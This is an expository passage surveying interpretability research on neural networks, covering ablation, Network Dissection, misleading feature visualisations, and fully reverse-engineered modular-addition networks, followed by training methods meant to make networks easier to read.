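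About 20% of the hidden units were highly active on any given input, and most of the others did almost nothing. A few had one clear role, such as a unit that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore also studied the layer as a whole. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then grouped the lists by similarity. Vowels and consonants separated completely, with vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter and consonant pairings more by sound.

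The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starts. The weights were completely different, and it was impossible to find units in different networks that did the same job, but the groupings were nearly the same. Part of the reason is that the distance between two lists stays the same if the units are reordered, or even if the whole layer is rotated, so the method ignores the differences that make single units hard to compare. Some of the grouping may also come from the researchers' labels, since they described each sound to the network by features such as voicing and vowel height.

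NETtalk also tolerated damage. Its weights had an average size of 0.8, and adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight had little effect on performance. With more damage, performance declined gradually, and retraining was much faster than the original learning. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. That may well be true, but adding noise to every weight is a different test from removing one unit, because small random errors partly cancel when a unit sums its inputs.

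### Single units against random mixtures

Researchers who work on images have more often studied units one at a time, by finding the images that excite a unit most and naming what they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, checked whether this reveals anything special about units. If φ(x) is the list of activations that a layer produces for an image x, the usual method looks for images with a high value of

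φ(x) · eᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 for unit i and a 0 for every other unit, so the product is just that unit's activation. They replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers v, which gives a random mixture of all the units.

On MNIST, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. The top images for one random mixture of units were all 2s, which share a loop at the lower left. The mixtures looked as coherent as the units, and the same was true of photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. Their evidence was thin, because they showed a few rows of images of each kind and judged them by eye, with no scores.

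Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement, and a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives the details. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit of a convolutional network, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared these places with each concept:

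IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

The areas are totals over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since marked and labelled areas of the same size need to overlap by only about 8% to pass it, although chance would usually give far less.

They then rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer at random, so that every unit became a mixture of the originals. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation destroyed no information, and after they retrained the later layers, the network scored 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The task therefore did not require concepts to line up with individual units, although training had lined many of them up.

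The two results are compatible because one test uses only the top images and the other uses the whole dataset. Suppose a random mixture gives dogs a weight of 0.6, wheels 0.5 and grass 0.4. If the layer responds very strongly to some dogs, the top ten images may all show dogs. Images with wheels rank a little lower, followed by images with grass, so the mixture matches "dog" poorly over the whole dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a mixture like this. Its top image patches looked like a consistent set of heads, but when they scored every image, it matched heads less well than the best single unit did. Images that look alike also tend to produce similar activations, so images that resemble a mixture's top image are likely to rank near it.

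*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that Network Dissection relies on a fixed list of concepts and equates matching one of them with being interpretable. A rotated unit could respond to something real that isn't on the list, but so could an unrotated one, so this probably doesn't explain the whole 80% drop.

How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found markedly fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations, even though that network was slightly more accurate. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a layer's axes to rotate during training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which extended the method to networks that generate images, acknowledges that the method relies on interpretable units emerging.

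These experiments mostly concern convolutional layers. AlexNet also has two fully connected hidden layers, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated images to excite their units. The images for some units showed a single recognisable thing, such as an arch, while those for others showed blends, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, regardless of the starting point used to generate them.

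### Removing units one at a time

Top images can show what a unit responds to, but not whether the network uses it. To find that out, researchers ablate the unit, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and measure how much worse the network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether the most specialised units matter most. Their measure of specialisation was

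selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μrest is its average on all the others. A unit that is equally active on every class scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one class scores 1.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with 128 units in each hidden layer, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). Removing many of the highly selective units had very little effect. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading.

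They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. In digit recognition, for example, most people would call a unit a perfect loop detector if it were equally active on every 0, 6, 8 and 9 and off for the rest. It scores only 0.5, because three of the nine other digits also turn it on. A unit that responds only to 7s scores 1 but can help with far fewer images.

In response, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage to each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. The overall figure hides such losses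 because it averages over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

For more than half the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will always look bad, so the comparison with random mixtures of units matters. Removing a random mixture did less concentrated damage than removing a single unit. Removing selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, which fits with their small effect on average accuracy. This is good evidence that the network uses some units for particular purposes.

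Averaging can't explain the MNIST result so easily, because with only ten digits, a 23-point loss on one would lower overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. Redundancy is a more likely explanation. Suppose the comparing network for XOR had two copies of h1, each with half the output weight, and an output above 0.4 counted as a 1. Removing either copy would leave an output of 0.5 at (1, 0), so every answer would still be right. Removing both would make the answer at (1, 0) wrong. Someone who tested units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy mattered.

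Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing the five units in AlexNet most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the field's conflicting results to its reliance on single-unit ablation. It cites work in which removing a selective unit sometimes hurt performance on a class other than the one the unit preferred, while improvements on other classes hid the loss. It also points out that ablation tests a trained network, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units to do well.

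The choice of replacement value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage than setting it to zero. This may be because ReLU units are often at zero in normal operation, so a zero disrupts later layers less than a constant intermediate value does.

### A chip with "Donkey Kong transistors"

Nobody fully knows how AlexNet works, so it is hard to tell when an ablation study of it has reached the wrong conclusion. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The 6502 and a nearly identical version of it ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Using a simulation of the chip with 3,510 transistors, they removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey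 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two bits, and Donkey Kong needs certain operations that the other games don't. A researcher who had only the removal results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors appeared to be.

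The same mistake is possible with a neural network, because the damage from an ablation depends on the test images as well as on the unit. The bed unit could respond to folded cloth or low rectangular shapes and still matter most for classifying bedrooms and youth hostels. Its label has better support than "Donkey Kong transistor" because its top images do show beds, and because Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested 365 classes rather than three games. But the ablation by itself shows only where the unit is needed. A unit that seems useless may also, like one of the 1,565 transistors, matter for something outside the test.

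Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same sum at every step. Playing a game mixes too many operations together, and classifying photographs probably does too.

### One BERT unit with three labels

A label based on a unit's top examples also depends on which examples were available. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the final layer shared a pattern that looked convincing within each dataset but differed between datasets. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they were about events and began with a date. On novels, they described people taking things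 out of bags and pockets.

The researchers then checked how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the ten were top sentences or chosen at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
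| Top sentences for a random mixture of units | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are real, since random sentences rarely had one. But single units showed patterns no more often than random mixtures of units did. This repeats Szegedy's result with blind annotators and a control group. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

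Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction are similar to each other, and their topic depends on the collection. Some directions do have a consistent meaning, but often only within one collection.

The result may not hold for every kind of unit. The 768 numbers in this study are a layer's final output and don't come straight from a rule like ReLU, so little in the design favours single units over mixtures. Network Dissection examined layers where ReLU acts on each unit separately and found single units easier to interpret than mixtures. Still, a researcher who used only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt that unit 221 was about songs.

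### Can people predict what excites a unit?

A good label should let someone predict the unit's response to a new image. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with 767 units from nine vision models and more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 online workers. Each worker saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images excited it more, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

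People were right about 80% of the time. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of cases. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger models nor more training images improved people's accuracy, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected that larger models might have enough units to avoid superposition, but they found no evidence of this in the scores.

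The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images were among those that excited the unit most and least in the whole dataset, and scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* adds that a choice between two images allows people to work by elimination. Someone who notices that one image resembles the examples that excite the unit least can pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. This works more often for some models than for others, so the score people could get without understanding the unit also varies.

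Workers did worse when the examples were generated feature visualisations. Photographs from the dataset were more helpful for every model.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these generated images can have nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They built a circuit into a photograph classifier using a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. In simplified form, with k a very large number:

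- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. On a generated image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers when the network sees real photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, the visualisations could show the Mona Lisa instead.

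Another version, which needs no detector, adds units that stay at zero on every natural image but switch on for the extreme activations that feature visualisation produces. In one layer of ResNet-50, another photograph classifier, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualisation without changing the accuracy. The checkerboard that cancels out over pen strokes would work similarly in a digit unit, because it would show up clearly in the image that excites the unit most.

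Someone would have to build these tricks deliberately, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely happen. Their finding about ordinary networks is more worrying. If a visualisation of a cat unit shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers leading to that unit as photographs of cats do. They found that visualisations and photographs mostly activate different units. They still consider feature visualisation useful, but it can't safely be the only evidence for a label.

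Using real images has problems too. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), most images above an activation cut-off may only just pass it, and a slight change in the cut-off can replace many of them. The paper proposes weighting every natural image x by exp(β × s(x)), where s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly to favour high values. In a small artificial test, the chosen sample shifted 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with a cut-off as with the weighting.

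### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The recent study closest to the digit classifier is *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025). It searched an MNIST network with convolutional and fully connected layers for rules such as "if unit 15 is below 0.68 and unit 9 is below 0.34, the digit has a circle". The best rules had an average precision of 99.6%, but they averaged 23.4 conditions and caught only 60.3% of the images they should have. For the digits that contain a line (1, 4 and 7) or a circle (0, 6, 8 and 9), the rules caught about 30%.

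These figures make the units look slightly harder to interpret than they are. Formica and colleagues accepted only rules with no errors on the training images and kept only one rule for each feature, so other rules might cover many of the images that these miss. But a unit that detected only circles would have produced a short rule with high coverage, and they found no such rule.

For language models, researchers now often replace the human judges with another AI model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to describe 100 randomly chosen units from each model, based on the text that activated each unit most. GPT-4o-mini then tried to sort 20 new pieces of text, using only the description, into those that activated the unit and those that didn't.

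| Model | Average score (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow layers | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, four times as wide | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, 32 times as wide | 0.667 |
| 32 times as wide, few units active at once | 0.866 |

In the ordinary models, a short description of a typical unit was only slightly better than no description. GPT-4o-mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same model did well on the units of the sparse network. A stronger model might still write better descriptions.

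*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a preprint from May 2026, compares units in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. In a manual check of 50 random units and 50 random features, the units seemed much less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In an automated comparison of 100 of each, Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations and predicted the activity, and the features again did clearly better.

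*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a smaller gap. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, imitates a layer's computation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Single units scored about as well as transcoder features on the examples that activated them most. They scored noticeably worse on examples from their whole range of activity, where one unit's examples formed several clusters, each coherent on its own. Many of the transcoder's features also closely matched a single unit. Some units in language models therefore probably have one describable meaning, but nobody can identify those units from their top examples alone.

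## Small networks that have been fully reverse-engineered

Researchers have worked out the whole computation of a few small networks, instead of labelling some of the units. The best-studied of these do modular addition, which is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. For instance, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because 7 is 2 more than 5.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Besides fully connected layers, a transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input using weights that the network calculates from that input. This one had one attention layer followed by a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, with about 227,000 parameters in all.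 It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other sums right.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by adding angles. It picks a frequency k and places the numbers around a circle so that counting from 0 to 113 goes round k times. With w = 2πk/113, the steps are:

1. Turn each input into a point on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
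2. Find the point for the sum, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is correct.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies.

This is short enough to do by hand modulo 5. At frequency 1, the numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the position of 2. At frequency 2, the numbers are 144° apart, and the angles for 3 and 4 add up to the equivalent of 288°, which is again the position of 2. The scores are as follows.

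| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers that score fairly well at one frequency score badly at the other. Combining frequencies matters much more modulo 113, where any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

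The evidence for this account is strong. The weights from the hidden units to the outputs are almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula at a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in activation, and replacing all 433 with their formulas had no effect on accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly worsened the network's performance. Removing everything else cut the network's error by 70%, so the part the explanation leaves out was not helping.

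Finding the waves depends on listing the inputs in the right order. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime had suggested that they use every frequency and a much less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the order of the numbers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so multiplying two nonzero numbers means adding their exponents modulo 4. To multiply 3 (2³) by 4 (2²), add the exponents to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹, or 2. When the researchers ordered the inputs by exponent, they could describe the same weights with only a few frequencies, and they found that the network multiplies by adding on a circle.

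### The Clock and the Pizza

The formulas in step 2 multiply one cosine by another. Attention can do this, but a ReLU layer can't do it directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore held the attention constant, which makes the transformer equivalent to a ReLU MLP, and trained it to add modulo 59. The model still learned to add and put the numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza; they call Nanda's algorithm the Clock.

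The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Modulo 5, three pairs of numbers add up to 2, and at frequency 1 their midpoints are:

| Pair | Angles | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 0.31 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, since 72° and 252° are opposite directions. Doubling the angle gives 144° in every case, which is the position of 2. A ReLU layer can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, and two ReLU units make an absolute value, as in the comparing network for XOR. The score for an answer c is then

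|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are almost opposite each other, this distance is close to zero and the network can hardly distinguish the answers. Other circles make up for this. At frequency 2, for example, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 0.81 from the centre instead of 0.31.

Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the network with constant attention, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts.

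Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes Pizza as adding vectors and Clock as adding angles. Both algorithms require the network to arrange the numbers in circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' experiments did so. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of them unexplained. These percentages partly reflect the settings they chose to sample, but even for addition, a researcher can't assume that a network uses one of the two known algorithms.

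### Hidden units as rectangles under a curve

Neither account explained how the hidden layer computes its output. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the 512 units and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input to check that it doubles the angle, which is easy with 3,481 pairs of numbers but impossible with every possible photograph.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, filled this gap for the Pizza. They found that each hidden unit works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an angle that sets which direction on the circle it responds to most. Its outgoing weights also follow a wave, and the phase of that wave is almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units at one frequency approximates an integral over all phases:

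∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c)

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each unit acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. Every unit therefore has a precise role, but its top examples probably wouldn't suggest that role. Removing a single unit takes away only one thin rectangle, so it would probably do little harm.

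When Yip and colleagues ran every input, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also used the weights alone to prove upper limits on the error, which ranged from 48% to 70%. These limits are much higher because the proof has to assume that the rectangles' errors all add up, whereas in practice many cancel. The explanation covers most, but not all, of the 151 networks trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, the input and output frequencies matched in all 512 units, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

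They also found that the outputs of the main Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, which the earlier description had missed. The R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.98 for the Clock formula and 0.86 for the Pizza formula. Each unit also responds weakly at twice its main frequency, which supports the correct answer just when a and b are nearly opposite.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of hidden units grows. Training therefore doesn't need to place the phases carefully, which may partly explain why it finds such solutions.

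Training one of Yip's networks takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Researchers took almost two years to get from the first explanation of such a network to this one, even though they knew from the start what the networks computed. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort".

### A hidden rule in a digit classifier

In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper gave contestants a small convolutional network and challenged them to recover the secret rule behind its training labels and show how the network implemented it. The rule, which he had made up, labelled about half the MNIST images 1 and the rest 0, whatever digit they showed. The network's test accuracy was 95.58%. Casper also gave some hints, including one MNIST image, a handwritten 1.

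Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe the winning solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. They began by running the MNIST images through the last hidden layer, which has 200 units. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, showed that two directions captured about 90% of the variation. Plotted along these directions, the images formed a V, with those labelled 0 at its corner.

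They then generated a feature visualisation for each unit. Many looked like a 1 or its negative. When they added the hint image to the plot, it was the furthest point along one arm of the V. The furthest image along the other arm was a 0, which didn't help, but the negative of the hint image lined up with that arm perfectly. After some trial and error, they found a rule that agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The rule labels an image 1 if it is very similar or very dissimilar to the hint image, and 0 if it is in between.

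Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, confirms that this was the idea, although he had measured the distance between images by adding up the absolute differences between their pixels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had used a weighted sum, but the two measures are nearly the same. If every pixel of the hint image t is exactly 0 or 1, then for any image x

Σ|x − t| = Σt − 2x·(t − ½)

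so the distance depends on x only through a weighted sum of its pixels. This probably made the network unusually easy to read, because it needed only one weighted sum and two cut-offs.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. They first ablated the detectors for the negative by setting them to zero, but this made the network label almost every image 1, because these units are normally below zero and the change raised them. Setting each unit to its lowest value on the dataset worked much better. Removing the detectors for the negative this way reduced accuracy to chance on images that resemble the negative and barely affected accuracy on the others.

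The strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a different image, chosen so that the swap shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Doing this to all 200 units at once left 93% to 94% of the labels unchanged, so about 6% of the network's behaviour remained unexplained.

Casper calls this solution a clear win for the field, and it is probably the best evidence that people can recover an unknown rule from a digit classifier. But Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that the solution relied on the dataset, a hint and several methods. They recovered the rule from weights alone, though in a network of a different design. Casper regrets giving the image as a hint, because one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network. He is confident that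 Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it, but nobody tested that, and several other contestants got stuck.

### Is the explanation shorter than the network?

The Clock is much shorter than the network it explains, with a formula and five frequencies in place of 227,000 parameters. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) formalized this test of an explanation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then measure the length of the proof. Running the network on every input always gives a valid proof, but it is very long and requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the weights.

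"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) compares 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the model works, and also to provide more. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors, which build up through the calculation and are hard to bound without checking each one. Yip and colleagues held their explanation to the same standard of proof, so they proved an error limit of 70% even though they could already measure an error of 5%.

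Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that many trained networks may have no short description. They regard a short description as necessary for understanding, at least so far. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No similar set of rules is known for Go, and any short list leaves out a great deal that matters.

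The same is true of much of what people know about the world. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in one famous song they are red. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle. A network that can reproduce them must store them, and so must any description that works as well as the network. The code that defines and trains a network can be under 100 lines, so Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn instead of what they end up with. They add that even networks trained on MNIST can't readily be compressed into a form people can read.

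The addition networks and Casper's classifier have short descriptions, which shows that training doesn't always produce unreadable weights. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's view, because they expect short descriptions where the task is simple, and each of these tasks has a one-sentence rule. No one knows of such a rule for recognising handwritten digits.

For a second challenge, Casper wrote a program of a few lines that labels pairs of numbers, and trained a small transformer on half of the pairs. The transformer labeled about 97% of the rest correctly. In a follow-up post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network produces its labels but didn't recover the program, and argued that the network had never learned it. Casper thinks the network mostly guesses from nearby examples, and he sees this as a reason to expect little from attempts to understand larger networks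 completely. One network trained on a deliberately odd rule is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the result does show that a network can do well on a task that a short program can solve without containing that program.

The argument about balloons applies only to descriptions that reproduce everything the network can do. A long description can still be useful if people can look up one part at a time, as they do with an encyclopedia.

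### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

A short explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it using each of the field's two main approaches.

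One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in a small network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign each unit in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent assignments, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

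The other approach starts from a logical formula and looks for units that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, the researchers copied those units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the formula predicts. They tried two formulas, and both passed, with 159 ways to match them to the network's units. Together, the two approaches gave 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible.

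This total probably overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In half of them, the first hidden unit computes NAND ("not both") and the second computes NOR ("neither"), and in the other half the roles are reversed. Both readings fit because each unit takes a low, middle or high value depending on how many inputs are on, while a logic gate has only two values, so the middle value can count as either one. It would be more accurate to say that both units count the inputs that are on, but the search allowed only logic gates.

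Some of the other differences between the 24 interpretations are even smaller. In several, a later unit computes "NAND or NOR", while in others it copies NAND. These always give the same output, because NAND is true whenever NOR is.

The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, since they are different parts of the network and each performs the whole task. The number of explanations also grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the formula-first approach. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

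Later studies found alternative circuits in language models too, but they disagree about how much the circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that were made of different parts but did the same thing and were interchangeable. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of hidden units and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

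Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. If people only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so will serve. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough for people who want a single explanation, because simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. A stricter standard would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out.

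How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers, so anyone who only wants correct sums can ignore the difference. Removing a behaviour from a network, however, requires knowing whether the behaviour relies on one of the 85 circuits or on several at once, because if one is disabled, another may still produce it.

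## Networks trained to be easier to read

Hinton shrank the weights of his family-tree network during training to make them easier to interpret. Later researchers changed the loss function, the activation rule and the number of connections for the same reason. Their studies also help identify what makes networks opaque. If changing one feature makes a network readable without affecting its accuracy, that feature probably contributed to the opacity.

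### Penalties on large weights

Hinton's method, now called weight decay, has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squares of the weights to the cost. Each update becomes

new weight = (1 − c) × old weight − (learning rate) × slope

where c is a small constant. This should clear much of the idle speckle from the digit classifier's pictures, because nothing in the training images pushes those weights back up.

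A penalty on squared weights doesn't push each unit towards a single meaning. Suppose two units carry one feature each, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating this code by 45° mixes both features into both units, but the squares of the weights still add up to 2, so the penalty doesn't change. A penalty on absolute values would push the network towards the unmixed code, because the absolute values add up to 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it.

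Baek and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31. Without weight decay, their standard network often failed on sums it hadn't seen. With strong weight decay, it learned the task and placed the numbers in a rough circle, but the circle accounted for far less than all of the variation in the values it stored for them.

### Harmonic loss

An ordinary output unit scores an image x by the weighted sum w·x, and training can always make the network more confident by making the weights larger. Baek and colleagues replaced the sum with a distance. Each digit i has a list of weights wᵢ, and its probability is

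pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ), where dᵢ is the distance between wᵢ and x

The constant n sets how sharply the probability falls with distance. With n = 2 and only two candidate digits, at distances 2 and 4, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The best value of wᵢ is now the image itself, so the weights for each digit settle near a typical example of that digit. Training with this "harmonic loss" also drives the border weights to zero, because every digit is blank at the borders and any nonzero weight there adds to the distance from the right answer.

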